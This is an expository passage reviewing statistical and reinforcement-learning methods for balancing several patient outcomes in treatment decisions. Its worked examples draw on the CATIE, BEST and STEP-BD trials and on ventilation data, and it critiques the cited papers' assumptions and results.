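| Strong practical domination under every later policy | 2.56 | 100% |

The increase from 2.26 to 4.14 occurs because Pareto dominance keeps moderate drugs that a weighted sum discards, and because the new method lets δ change between visits. The comparison can't separate these two effects. An analysis that used a weighted sum at each visit but still let δ change between visits would show how much of the increase comes from letting δ change. Lizotte and Laber's algorithm can apply such a weighted-sum test, but they don't report this analysis.

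### Who makes the final choice

Lizotte and Laber argue that, of two acceptable tests, the one that offers more choice is preferable. Yet strong practical domination kept 4.30 of the five drugs on average, even with the warned drugs removed, and in 45% of states it removed none. A patient in one of those states learns only that no drug can be ruled out. Lizotte and Laber suggest also showing each drug's predicted outcomes.

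Laber and colleagues tested how much screening helps in a simulation with two treatments. They modelled a clinician who picks the treatment that best fits the patient's true weight 75% of the time. When 80% of patients had one clearly best treatment, screening helped a great deal. Even a clinician who always made the worst choice from the recommended set did better than one who chose from all the treatments and was right 75% of the time. When 80% of patients faced meaningful effects in opposite directions, screening rarely removed a treatment and so made almost no difference. Screening therefore helps least when the decision depends most on the patient's preferences. The 75% was an assumption, and real clinicians may do better or worse.

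Leaving the choice open can be useful when the clinic has information that the program lacks. Laber and colleagues analysed a depression trial that compared the drug nefazodone alone with nefazodone plus psychotherapy. The therapy could require two clinic visits a week, a burden that neither measured outcome included. For most patients, the rule recommended either the combination or a choice between the two treatments. A patient given the choice could reasonably take the drug alone if they lived far from the clinic.

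But the choice can also pass to someone with no more right to make it than the engineer who would otherwise have set δ. If a busy clinic gives everyone the first drug on the list, its habits determine the trade-off, and unlike a written reward function, they may leave no record for a patient to question.

Choosing again at the next visit doesn't undo the first choice. A patient at δ = 0.1 who is offered X and Y will probably take X, but a list that names only the two treatments doesn't show that taking X gives up the chance of (3, 9). A clinic could show the later options beside each first treatment, so that patients who expect their priorities to change can consider those options when they first choose.

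### Later methods

Some later work has returned to sets based on a single reward. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) suggest that when survival is the reward in sepsis, many doses will be nearly tied, and doctors can choose among them by side effects or the patient's wishes. They define the permitted loss as a percentage of what is achievable from the patient's current state, because a fixed loss that is acceptable for a healthier patient could be devastating for a very sick one. Unlike Milani Fard and Pineau's method, theirs learns directly from data without a model of how patients move between states. They prove that it finds a suitable policy only when rewards are never negative and patients can't return to an earlier state, though intensive care patients may.

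These sets accommodate a preference only if acting on it reduces the chance of survival very little. If the permitted loss is 5%, a patient who would accept a 10% lower chance of survival to avoid a treatment may find no suitable option.

The value of a set also depends on what clinicians do with it. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its evaluation with a choice function, a model of how clinicians pick from the treatments they are offered. The method is meant for treatments whose outcomes can't be reliably distinguished using the data, a problem that the CATIE sets did not account for.

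Ranking the outcomes is another way to avoid weights. Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*, assume that experts can rank outcomes by priority but can't combine them into a meaningful score. They show that a regime optimal by their definition also gives the highest average benefit under a large class of ways to value the outcomes, and they apply their method to a SMART on preventing HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Experts may find it easier to rank outcomes than to weight them, but a patient whose top priority changes from reducing symptoms to avoiding weight gain would need a new ranking.

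*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* also allows preferences to change between visits, but it recommends the one treatment that should satisfy the patient most, so the quality of its advice depends on how accurately it estimates the patient's preference weight. Its developers tested it in simulations and say they know of no earlier method that considers patient preference across several stages with more than two treatments. Lizotte and Laber's method handles several stages and treatments, but it leaves patients to apply their own preferences.

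## Chronic back pain: estimating each patient's weights from questionnaires

A set of acceptable treatments leaves the final choice to patients, some of whom would rather have a recommendation. To recommend a treatment for a particular patient, a program needs that patient's weights. A statistical model can estimate them from answers to simpler questions, such as whether the patient would accept more pain in order to be more active.

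### A back pain trial and its single score

Chronic low back pain affects 10–20% of American adults. Several treatments help a little on average, but some patients improve a lot and others not at all. According to *The Back Pain Consortium (BACPAC) Research Program*, doctors had no algorithm for choosing between treatments based on a patient's characteristics.

The Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments (BEST) trial is meant to supply one. It is a SMART with two 12-week stages at twelve US sites. *Statistical Design and Rationale of the Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments (BEST)* (Sperger, Kidwell and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Researchers randomly assign each participant to enhanced self-care, acceptance and commitment therapy (a psychological treatment), the drug duloxetine, or exercise with manual therapy. The next step depends on two scores after 12 weeks. One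 is the patient's rating of overall change, from 1 (best) to 7. The other is the PEG score, which averages three ratings from 0 (best) to 10, for pain, its effect on enjoyment of life and its effect on general activity.

| Rating of change | PEG score | Second 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Below 4 | Continue the first treatment |
| 1–2 | 4 or more | Add a randomly chosen treatment |
| 3–4 | Any | Add or switch, at random |
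| 5–7 | Any | Switch to a randomly chosen treatment |

Patients who start with self-care can add a treatment but not switch, because they can't unlearn what they were taught.

The trial's planned primary analysis estimates which regime most improves the PEG score at 24 weeks. Sperger and colleagues wanted 630 people to complete the trial, which in their simulations gave an 81% chance of finding a regime at least 90% as good as the best one, as measured by PEG. PEG gives each of its three ratings a weight of one third. A patient with ratings of 7 for pain, 4 for enjoyment and 4 for activity therefore scores 5, the same as a patient with ratings of 2, 6 and 7, although the first is in much more pain and the second has more trouble with daily activities. Someone with ratings of 1, 1 and 9 can do very little but scores 3.7, low enough to continue the same treatment if they also report good overall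 change. Depression, anxiety and sleep are secondary outcomes, so they don't enter the primary analysis directly.

The data could also support an analysis based on each patient's preferences. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023; since revised) describes three kinds of preference question in BEST. At the start and again after 12 weeks, patients choose between two described scenarios in each of 12 questions and rank three outcomes by importance. After each treatment, they rate their satisfaction with it from 1 to 7.

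### From one decision to several

Butler and colleagues showed in 2018 how to use such answers for a single decision. As Zitovsky and colleagues describe it, the method relies on item response theory, which educational testers use to infer a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers. Butler and colleagues used it to infer a patient's preference between two outcomes. They then looked for the treatment rule that maximised each patient's weighted sum of those outcomes. Their simulations drew on the first phase of CATIE, the schizophrenia trial, and used ten yes-or-no questions about attitudes to drugs.

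In 2021, Zhong and colleagues extended the approach to two decisions with a method called SAPP-Q-Learning. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* as trading off quality of life against survival. It also handles patients who are still alive when a study ends and whose full survival time is therefore unknown.

Zitovsky and colleagues' method, Latent Utility Q-Learning (LUQ-Learning), allows any fixed number of decisions and outcomes and can combine several kinds of question. "Latent" means nobody observes the weights directly.

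### What an answer says about the weights

Each patient has a list, E, of nonnegative weights that add up to 1. With two objectives, E is (1 − δ, δ). The patient's outcomes are a second list, Y, and the patient's utility is the weighted sum E·Y. Outcomes must be on comparable scales, with higher scores better, so Zitovsky and colleagues subtract the PEG ratings from 10.

Suppose duloxetine gives a patient 5 points for pain relief and 2 for physical function, while exercise gives 3 and 6. Suppose also that half of patients are pain-focused, with weights of 0.9 on pain relief and 0.1 on function, and the other half are function-focused, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. For a new patient, the mean weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so duloxetine has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. Exercise has 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2 and is the better choice.

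The clinic now asks whether the patient would accept more pain to be more active. Suppose 75% of function-focused patients and 25% of pain-focused patients answer yes. This patient answers no, which raises the chance that they are pain-focused from 50% to 75%, and the mean weights become (0.75, 0.25). Duloxetine is then worth 4.25 and exercise 3.75, so this one answer changes the recommendation from exercise to duloxetine.

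LUQ-Learning works in the same way but lets the weights take any values. For three outcomes, Zitovsky and colleagues give each patient two hidden scores, V₁ and V₂, and convert them into weights:

E = (exp V₁, exp V₂, 1) / (exp V₁ + exp V₂ + 1)

The probability of a particular answer to a two-way question is

1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁·V))

where β₀ and β₁ belong to the question. If a component of β₁ is large, the answer reveals a lot about that component of V. The program first estimates these constants from everyone's answers. For each patient, it then draws 2,000 possible sets of weights from an assumed population distribution, counts each set according to how well it predicts that patient's answers, and takes the average.

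The model also uses satisfaction ratings as evidence. A patient who is dissatisfied despite good pain relief, and still can't work, probably puts a high weight on function. The ranking question has its own error model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. With the constants chosen for the BEST simulations, a patient's first ranking matches their true order only about 32% of the time, and their second about 76%. Nothing in the simulation explains why patients' rankings become so much more reliable in 12 weeks.

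### Multiplying two averages

The calculations above used mean weights and expected outcomes. LUQ-Learning does the same at the last decision:

expected utility = (expected weights, given the history) · (expected outcomes, given the history and treatment)

One model can estimate the weights from questionnaires while another predicts the outcomes, and each can be replaced without changing the other. The product of the weights and predicted outcomes is one number per treatment, so ordinary Q-learning can use it.

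But the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. Zitovsky and colleagues therefore assume sequential preference independence: given a patient's recorded history, including the questionnaire answers, the patient's true weights must not help predict which treatment they will get or how their health will develop. Randomisation in a SMART guarantees this for the treatment, but it can't guarantee it for how the patient's health develops.

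Exercise therapy is an obvious case where it could fail. Among patients who answered no, 75% are pain-focused. If function-focused patients practise more at home, they might score 9 for function after exercise therapy while pain-focused patients score 5. The average is still 6, so the program values exercise at 3.75 as before. Yet exercise is worth 3.2 to pain-focused patients and 7.2 to function-focused ones, an average of 4.2. The program therefore undervalues exercise by 0.45 points, nearly all of duloxetine's lead. More detailed questions would reduce the error by helping the program tell the two groups apart and predict their outcomes separately.

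At earlier decisions, multiplying the averages would give the wrong answer even if the assumption held. Suppose a patient's type is unclear at the first visit but will be clear by the second. The program will then give duloxetine to pain-focused patients, for whom it is worth 4.7, and exercise to function-focused patients, for whom it is worth 5.1. The average is 4.9. Across both groups, the expected outcomes are 4 for pain relief and 4 for function, and multiplying these by the mean weights gives only 4.0. This figure is too low because it doesn't account for later treatment being matched to each patient's answers. LUQ-Learning avoids this error by estimating the best utility for each patient at the last visit, then regressing those values on earlier histories and treatments, as in the standard backward calculation.

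### When the weights remain uncertain

Zitovsky and colleagues offer two alternatives to using the mean weights. The modal policy picks the treatment that is best under the largest share of the patient's plausible weights. The robust policy picks the treatment with the best worst case over a region of weights around the mean.

Suppose a patient's answers make them 55% likely to be pain-focused. The modal policy recommends duloxetine, because it is probably the better treatment for this patient. With the mean weights of (0.63, 0.37), however, exercise scores higher, 4.11 to 3.89, because a function-focused patient would lose 2.2 points by taking duloxetine, while a pain-focused patient would lose only 1.4 by doing exercise.

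A moderate treatment that scored 3.9 for both pain relief and function would be worth 3.9 whatever the weights. Either duloxetine or exercise is always worth at least 4, so no patient with known weights would get the moderate treatment. But if the robust policy covers weights within one standard deviation of the mean, the weight on function could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67. Exercise could then be worth as little as 3.21 and duloxetine as little as 2.99, so the robust policy would choose the moderate treatment. The analyses of CATIE kept moderate drugs by dropping the weighted sum, but a weighted sum can also keep a moderate treatment when the weights are uncertain.

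Zitovsky and colleagues also bound how much expected utility these policies can lose compared with using the mean. If a treatment is best under a share α of the plausible weights, the loss at a single decision is at most

√((1 − α)/α) × s

where s is the standard deviation of the difference in utility between that treatment and the one the mean favours. For the patient above, α is 0.55 and s is 1.79, so the bound is 1.62 points, while the actual loss is 0.22. The bound is loose here, but it falls to zero as the answers pin down the weights.

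The paper's tighter bound for the robust policy appears to contain an error. It multiplies the size of the region by the standard deviation of the chosen treatment's utility. That standard deviation is zero for the moderate treatment, so the bound would allow no loss, yet choosing this treatment over exercise loses 0.21. The proof reverses two terms. Using the standard deviation for exercise, the treatment that the mean favours, raises the bound to 0.90, and it then holds. Zitovsky and colleagues add up the losses over several visits, but their proof multiplies the two averages at every visit, so the bounds are best supported for a single decision.

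### What the simulations found

All the paper's evidence comes from simulated patients. Zitovsky and colleagues imitated the structure of BEST and CATIE but didn't apply their method to patients from either trial. The simulated weights also affected health only through recorded answers, which guarantees the independence that exercise therapy might violate.

For the BEST version, they generated 400 sets of training data at each of five sample sizes, from 300 to 4,800 patients, and tested the resulting policies on new simulated patients. They compared LUQ-Learning with a policy that gave the three outcomes equal weights, one that maximised the final satisfaction rating, and one that knew each patient's true weights. All four used random forests, a flexible kind of regression. These are the average gains in utility, on a 0–10 scale, over the trial's own random assignment:

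| Policy | 300 patients | 600 patients | 4,800 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights known | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.303 |
| LUQ-Learning | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.288 |
| Equal weights | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.277 |
| Final satisfaction | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.341 |

With 600 patients, about as many as in BEST, LUQ-Learning beat equal weights by 0.006 points. Even perfect knowledge of the weights added only 0.019 points, and no patient would notice either difference.

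The equal-weights result is puzzling. In the published design, the final treatment doesn't affect the first outcome, and it changes the second and third by equal and opposite amounts. The three outcomes therefore average 5 under every treatment. A program that maximises this average has no basis for choosing between treatments and should do about as well as random assignment, but the table reports a gain of 0.171 for it. Unless the published description is incomplete, the narrow margin between the two methods is a poor guide to the value of knowing patients' weights.

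The satisfaction policy's results are also hard to explain. The policy did worst in small samples, but with 4,800 patients it beat even the policy given the true weights, and the difference over 400 runs is unlikely to be due to chance. This is possible because the policy given the true weights still has to estimate outcomes. Zitovsky and colleagues write that knowing the weights gave the largest gains, but that isn't true of the results for 4,800 patients.

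They then tried longer courses of treatment, with up to eight decisions, and removed the conflict between outcomes. With 600 patients and two decisions, LUQ-Learning gained 1.17 points, compared with 1.15 with equal weights and 1.25 with known weights. With eight decisions, the figures were 1.25, 1.21 and 1.30. Longer courses bring more questionnaire answers, which may be why LUQ-Learning came closer to the policy with known weights.

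The method did much better in the CATIE version, which had one decision and two outcomes in strong conflict. With 200 patients, LUQ-Learning gained 3.27 points and Butler and colleagues' method 2.37, while knowing the weights would have gained 3.83. The two methods differed even more in how accurately they estimated the weights:

| Average error in the weights | 100 patients | 1,500 patients |
|---|---|---|
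| LUQ-Learning | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| Butler and colleagues' method | 0.214 | 0.196 |

Oddly, the older method hardly improved with 15 times as many patients. One possible reason is that yes-or-no answers alone don't show which end of the hidden scale corresponds to which preference. Reversing the sign of V for every patient and of β₁ for every question leaves the probability of each answer unchanged but swaps the two weights. An analyst has to determine the direction some other way, such as by specifying which answer shows concern about side effects. LUQ-Learning can infer it from the satisfaction ratings, because satisfied patients tend to have done well on the outcomes they value. If the older method got the direction wrong in about half the runs, its average error would be close to the one reported.

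Extra data also did not help LUQ-Learning when it was based on a wrong assumption about how weights vary across the population. In a second BEST simulation, this flaw made its error in estimating the weights about five times as large as without the flaw at 600 patients, and more than twelve times as large at 4,800. Zitovsky and colleagues recommend comparing several candidate models on held-out answers and checking whether the chosen model reproduces the pattern of patients' real answers.

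### One set of weights per patient

In LUQ-Learning's model, a patient's weights, E, never change. The program updates its estimate of E at each visit because new answers add information about the same weights, so old answers count as much as equally informative recent ones. Zitovsky and colleagues describe their longer simulations as including preferences that evolve over time, but they drew each patient's weights once and changed only the constants that link the weights to the answers.

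Suppose a clinic asks several equally informative versions of the question about accepting more pain. The patient answers no four times at the first visit and yes three times at the second, after months of being unable to work. The program counts one more no than yes and estimates mean weights of (0.75, 0.25), so it recommends duloxetine. The three recent answers alone would give (0.32, 0.68), which strongly favours exercise.

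To allow for drift, the model would need separate weights for each visit and a rule for how they change. Suppose each patient has a 20% chance of switching between pain-focused and function-focused from one visit to the next. Older answers then count for less, so the same seven answers give weights of about (0.37, 0.63), and the program recommends exercise.

That 20% would have to come from data, but patients in BEST answer the two-way questions only twice, 12 weeks apart, which is too seldom to separate drift from random error. The model also lets the constants for each question differ between visits. If many patients came to care more about function, the estimates could show a change in the questions' meaning instead of a change in the patients. To prevent this, some questions would need to keep the same constants throughout.

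Drift would also raise again the question of which weights should apply to the final outcomes. If the designer uses the latest weights, the program has to predict at the first visit what they will be under each possible treatment. If a treatment changes both a patient's health and what the patient cares about, the program can no longer estimate the weights and the outcomes separately.

Zitovsky and colleagues advise clinics to use validated questionnaires that measure stable, long-term trade-offs rather than temporary satisfaction with a treatment. This advice suits a model with fixed weights, although their own model uses satisfaction ratings. The advice doesn't help a patient whose long-term trade-offs have changed.

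## Bipolar disorder and ventilation: inferring the weights from clinicians' decisions

Few hospitals ask patients the kind of questions that LUQ-Learning needs, but their records contain thousands of treatment decisions. If clinicians mostly choose what is best for each patient, we can infer something about the trade-off from their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that would explain the recorded decisions.

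### What a choice reveals

In the first section's example, drug A was better below δ = 0.43 and drug B above it. If a clinician always picks the better drug and chooses A, they must be using a δ below 0.43. Suppose another patient would score 70 for symptoms and 30 for weight control on drug A, and 60 and 50 on drug B. For this patient, B is better above δ = 0.33. If the clinician chooses B, and both patients have the same δ, then δ must lie between 0.33 and 0.43. More patients with different expected outcomes would narrow the range further.

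An analyst can't infer a preference from the choice of a drug that is better on both objectives, because that drug is best at every δ, or from random assignment in a trial. Clinicians also make mistakes, so one choice that doesn't fit a weight shouldn't rule out that weight, and the analyst needs some model of how often mistakes happen.

### Estimating the weight and the clinicians' accuracy together

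Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, built such a model for a single choice between two treatments with two outcomes. Their program works like this:

1. It predicts both outcomes under each treatment from the patient's characteristics.
2. For a candidate δ, it works out which treatment is better for each patient.
3. It estimates the probability that clinicians chose the better treatment. This can be the same for everyone or depend on the patient's characteristics.
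4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for many values of δ and keeps the combination that makes the recorded choices most likely.

The weight can also depend on the patient's characteristics, in which case the program estimates how much each of them raises or lowers it.

In simulations with a true δ of 0.75 and 100 patients, the estimates averaged 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05 when clinicians chose correctly 80% of the time. When clinicians chose correctly only 60% of the time, the estimates averaged 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.24. With 500 patients, that standard deviation fell to 0.08, so a large enough sample can make up for fairly poor decisions.

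### Antidepressants in bipolar disorder

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and of mania. Antidepressants may relieve the depression but can set off mania. Luckett and colleagues applied their method to the Systematic Treatment Enhancement Program for Bipolar Disorder (STEP-BD), using the part of the study in which clinicians prescribed as they saw fit. They counted patients who took any of ten antidepressants as treated.

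They ran the analysis once with depression and mania as the objectives, and once with depression and side effects. The table gives the weight on the second objective, δ (they report the weight on depression, 1 − δ), the estimated share of patients who got the better treatment, and the predicted scores under the learned policy. Lower scores are better. Figures for models that vary between patients are averages.

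| Second objective | What varies between patients | δ | Clinicians chose the better treatment | Depression score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Nothing | 0.96 | 43% | 2.336 | 0.857 |
| Mania | Clinicians' accuracy | 0.96 | 44% | 2.324 | 0.838 |
| Mania | Accuracy and δ | 0.67 | 45% | 2.321 | 0.804 |
| Side effects | Nothing | 0.40 | 46% | 2.377 | 0.156 |
| Side effects | Clinicians' accuracy | 0.90 | 47% | 2.384 | 0.159 |
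| Side effects | Accuracy and δ | 0.62 | 49% | 2.430 | 0.161 |

Under standard care, the scores were 2.480 for depression, 0.868 for mania and 0.172 for side effects, so every learned policy did better on both of its objectives.

By these estimates, though, clinicians chose the worse treatment for more than half of their patients, which casts some doubt on a method that relies on their good judgement. Luckett and colleagues prove that enough data would determine the weights if clinicians were always more likely than not to choose the better treatment. They also give weaker technical conditions, so choosing the better treatment less than half the time doesn't by itself invalidate the estimates.

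The calculation allows such figures because a rule that clinicians often break can fit their choices as well as one they often follow. Suppose one weight's recommendations match the clinicians' choices for 43 of 100 patients and another's match for 55. If accuracy is the same for everyone, the program chooses the first weight, because 43 is further from 50. In the extreme case where the two outcomes conflict for every patient, δ = 0 with clinicians right 43% of the time fits exactly as well as δ = 1 with clinicians right 57% of the time. The technical conditions exclude that case, but the program can still choose a weight under which most clinicians are wrong.

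The estimated weights are also unstable. In the side-effects analysis, letting clinicians' accuracy vary moved δ from 0.40 to 0.90. At 0.40, one point on the side-effect scale is worth two-thirds of a point of depression, and at 0.90 it is worth nine points. Nothing about the patients or their treatment had changed. (The paper says that the third model puts more weight on depression than the other two do, but its own table puts that weight between theirs.)

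The recorded outcomes may explain the instability. Taking an antidepressant was associated with less depression and about the same level of mania in patients with no history of substance abuse, but with more of both in patients with such a history. If these differences reflect the drugs' effects, one option is at least as good on both objectives in each group, so a clinician's choice reveals little about δ. The policy's main recommendation, to avoid antidepressants in patients with a history of substance abuse, could then be sound even though the inferred weight is unreliable.

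Luckett and colleagues report that the policies in the side-effects analysis improved on standard care by 5.2%, 5.7% and 6.1% as the models became more flexible. But the predicted scores for both depression and side effects got worse from each model to the next. The percentages rise because each policy is scored with its own estimated weights. Worse scores on both objectives might be justified if the weights differ between patients, because the policy could be giving each person what matters most to them. This can't justify the second policy, which uses one δ for everyone and does worse than the first on both objectives.

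### A test against a known weight

In Luckett and colleagues' model, a clinician can be as likely to get an easy decision wrong as a difficult one. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive Weight Learning for Multiple Outcome Optimization with Continuous Treatment*, assume instead that the probability of choosing a treatment depends on its value. If U(a) is the weighted sum for treatment a, then

P(clinician chooses a) = exp(k × U(a)) / sum of exp(k × U(b)) over all treatments b

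where a larger k means more accurate choices. With k = 0.1, a clinician picks the better of two drugs 62% of the time when it leads by 5 points and 91% of the time when it leads by 23. Wang and Wang require k to be positive, so their program can't conclude that clinicians prefer worse treatments.

The researchers tested the method on 80 patients who had radiation treatment for tumours. A higher dose controls the tumour better but does more damage to the liver. Clinical experts had already specified weights of 0.60 on avoiding toxicity and 0.40 on tumour control, so the researchers could check their estimate against a known answer. They estimated the weight on avoiding toxicity at 0.55, with a 95% interval of 0.525 to 0.586.

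Wang and Wang call this close to the true value, and it is far better than a guess. But the interval excludes 0.60, probably because it doesn't allow for errors in the model that predicts the outcomes. The estimate also implies that one case of toxicity is as bad as 1.2 cases of tumour progression, whereas the experts' figure was 1.5.

When they let the weight vary, the estimate was 0.65 for patients with tumours under 5 cm and 0.51 for those with larger ones (p = 0.07). Wang and Wang find it reasonable that sicker patients would care more about controlling the tumour. But if doctors had applied the experts' weights to everyone, the weight would be the same for both groups. Either the doctors departed from those weights for large tumours, or the difference in the estimates reflects something other than preferences.

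### Seven weights for ventilation and sedation

Researchers had applied inverse reinforcement learning to intensive care some years earlier. A patient who comes off a ventilator too soon may need the breathing tube put back, while one who stays on too long faces more complications and higher costs. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer how doctors balance these risks. They used 707 admissions from MIMIC-III, the database used in many of the sepsis studies. Every ten minutes, their program decides whether the patient should be on the ventilator and chooses one of four levels of the sedative propofol.

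The researchers took the parts of the reward from hospital guidelines and earlier work, and left only the seven weights to be learned. The weights add up to 1:

| Part of the reward | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity in a safe range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for sharp changes in these | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off it | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it with poor oxygen readings or settings | 0.08 |
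| Time on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Penalty for going back on | 0.02 |

To find the weights, the program starts with one set, works out the best policy for it and calculates how likely the doctors' recorded actions would be with those weights. The formula is like Wang and Wang's, but uses a Q-function instead of U, so an action's value includes its expected later rewards. The program then changes the weights slightly and repeats the calculation, tending to move towards weights that make the doctors' actions more likely.

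Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra time on the ventilator. But a policy trained with seven equal weights matched the doctors' decisions 53.5% of the time, almost as often as the 53.9% for the policy trained with the learned weights. Equal weights make time on the ventilator as important as going back on it, while the learned weights make it 14 times as important. The recorded decisions therefore provide little evidence about which set of weights better describes what doctors want.

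Policies trained with three sets of random weights matched only 14–24% of clinicians' decisions, so the records seem to rule out some weights. Yet one of these sets was closer to equal weights than the learned set. Yu and colleagues also report that learning was slow and unstable with the random weights, so the poor matches may be partly due to failed training.

The learned policy matched 99.7% of clinicians' ventilation decisions, but a rule that simply repeated the previous setting could do about as well. The test patients had about 1,060 ten-minute steps each, so if a typical patient went on or off the ventilator twice, that rule would match 99.8% of the time. On sedation, the policy matched 63.4% of decisions for patients who needed the breathing tube more than once, but only 44.5% of the decisions that the researchers had classed as expert, which were those for patients whose treatment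 went smoothly.

Even the meaning of the largest weight is unclear. Yu and colleagues describe that part of the reward as a penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator, but their printed formula adds it instead of subtracting it, which would reward keeping patients on it.

### Why many rewards fit the same decisions

More records would not remove this ambiguity entirely. As the sepsis section described, some hints can be added to a reward without changing the best policy. A perfect decision-maker would make the same choices with or without such a hint, so we can't tell from the choices which reward the decision-maker had in mind. Yu and colleagues reduced the number of candidates by fixing the parts of the reward in advance, but the answer then depends on the parts they chose. If doctors cared about a patient's comfort, none of the seven weights could show it directly.

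This matters less for describing a policy than for discovering a preference. Duke and colleagues rank outcomes by priority instead of weighting them, and use inverse reinforcement learning to find a weighted sum for which their regime is approximately optimal. One weighting that fits is enough for them to compare the regime with others on a single scale.

### Habit, shortage and hidden differences between patients

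Suppose an intensive care unit is full, so doctors take patients off ventilators a little earlier than usual. A program without data on bed availability will infer that these doctors put a high weight on shortening ventilation. If a hospital uses that weight to train a policy, the policy will keep taking patients off early even when beds are available.

Yu and colleagues ran into this problem in their first attempt, which used a simpler method and did not converge. They attributed the failure partly to features such as length of stay, which depend on bed shortages and doctors' habits as well as the patient's needs. Their second method converged, but it used the same kind of records, which still reflected those shortages and habits.

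Money can have a similar effect. Luckett and colleagues let δ depend on whether a patient had medical insurance. Insurance was associated with more weight on depression in the mania analysis and less in the side-effects analysis, though neither association was clearly different from zero. A clear association could have meant that insured patients had different preferences, or only that they could afford different treatments. They also found strong statistical evidence that δ varies between patients, but their test assumes that the model of clinicians' decisions is correct. Differences in price or prescribing habits could produce the same result.

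Researchers could check for such effects by recording them. If the inferred weight on ventilator time rises whenever the unit is more than 90% full, part of that weight reflects the shortage of beds. Days with empty beds would give a better estimate of clinicians' preferences, although habits formed on busy days may persist.

Unrecorded differences between patients cause a different error. Suppose an antidepressant really improves depression by 10 points and worsens mania by 5, so prescribing it is right for any δ below 0.67. If doctors give it mostly to patients who are sicker in ways the record doesn't capture, the drug may appear to improve depression by only 4 points. An analyst would then think prescribing it makes sense only below δ = 0.44, and would misjudge a doctor who rightly prescribes it with δ = 0.6.

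STEP-BD had both an observational part and a randomised part, and this error doesn't arise in the randomised part. Luckett and colleagues used the randomised data only to help choose which patient characteristics to include. An analyst could also use those data to estimate the drugs' effects, then infer the weights from the choices clinicians made in the observational part.

### Newer methods and imperfect decisions

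Recent work tries harder to separate good decisions from bad ones. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) infer a reward from all the records, remove the half of the patients' records whose decisions fit that reward worst, and then infer the reward again. They applied this method to 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. It treats the consensus among clinicians as the standard, so withholding an aggressive treatment because the patient refused it may look like a mistake.

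Their sepsis results also show how a common patient state can be mistaken for a goal. In the 25 states with the highest inferred rewards after pruning, patients were breathing pure oxygen on average. Doctors give pure oxygen to people whose lungs are failing and wouldn't consider needing it a good result. Their technique searches for rewards that reproduce how often patients reach each state, so frequent states can get high rewards whether or not anyone wants them.

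In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with a clinical rule that picks out decisions with immediate bad effects where a better option was evident. They train one policy to imitate those decisions and another to avoid them, then mix the two to get a third policy of intermediate quality. From these they learn a reward that reflects the ranking of the three policies. On records of sepsis and diabetes, their final policy had an estimated death rate 19.6% lower than the best competing method, and 12.2% lower rates of high blood sugar. Perera and colleagues accept that several reward functions could explain the same behaviour and settle for one of them. The learned reward also depends heavily on the rule for spotting bad decisions, and whoever writes that rule has to decide which effects count as bad.

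Most of these methods still infer one reward for everyone. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) relaxes this assumption with two methods. One sorts records into groups with different reward functions. The other, THEMES, divides each record into periods and lets the reward change between them. THEMES outperformed the methods it was compared with on three sets of clinical records. However, a change in the inferred reward halfway through a hospital stay could reflect either preference drift or a change of doctor.

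Researchers disagree about what an unusual decision means. Bovenzi and colleagues look for error in it, while *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes treating clinicians' overrides of a program's advice as information about what the program's reward should be, and uses them to update it. An override could be a mistake or have a good reason, so a hospital that wants to learn from overrides should ask clinicians to note the reason, such as a patient's wish, a side effect or a drug that was out of stock.

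### When patients and clinicians disagree

Even a perfect estimate of clinicians' weights might not match their patients' preferences. In Slevin and colleagues' survey, cancer patients accepted harsh treatment for much smaller benefits than their doctors and nurses would. Luckett and colleagues treat clinicians' choices as a stand-in for patients' preferences, which is reasonable when the two decide together. If the clinician decides alone, the choices reflect at best a guess at what the patient wants. Most records don't show how a decision was reached, but researchers could give some of the patients questionnaires and compare their answers with the inferred weights.

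Another approach is to train a program on judgements from both sides. Templin and colleagues tested this with PiPrO in a simulation of 10,000 cases, each with one correct answer, such as whether a patient will take their medication. A language model produced two numerical summaries of each case, one from the community's point of view and one from a physician's. A small neural network turns each summary into a score, and the program combines them:

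combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

It then converts the result into a probability and a yes-or-no recommendation.

The simulated community answers every case, but some of its answers are randomly reversed. The physicians answer only a sample of cases, and they lean towards saying that the patient will take the medication. The program first trains the network for 100 rounds, then tries different values of α and favours those that produce more agreement with the two groups.

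The average squared error fell from about 0.16 to 0.02. α moved in a sensible direction, towards the physicians when the community's answers became noisier and towards the community when the physicians became more biased. It stayed near 0.5 when both got worse. When only one group's answers were poor, α tended to go almost to 0 or 1, even though predictions were most accurate with α between about 0.4 and 0.6.

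This may be because Templin and colleagues use α both to combine the two groups' scores and to weight each group's agreement with the recommendations in the program's reward. Suppose the recommendations agree with the community 90% of the time and with physicians 80% of the time. The reward is then 0.9α + 0.8(1 − α), which is highest at α = 1. Any lasting difference in agreement pushes α towards the group that already agrees more, and the program's mild penalty for extreme values may be too weak to prevent this.

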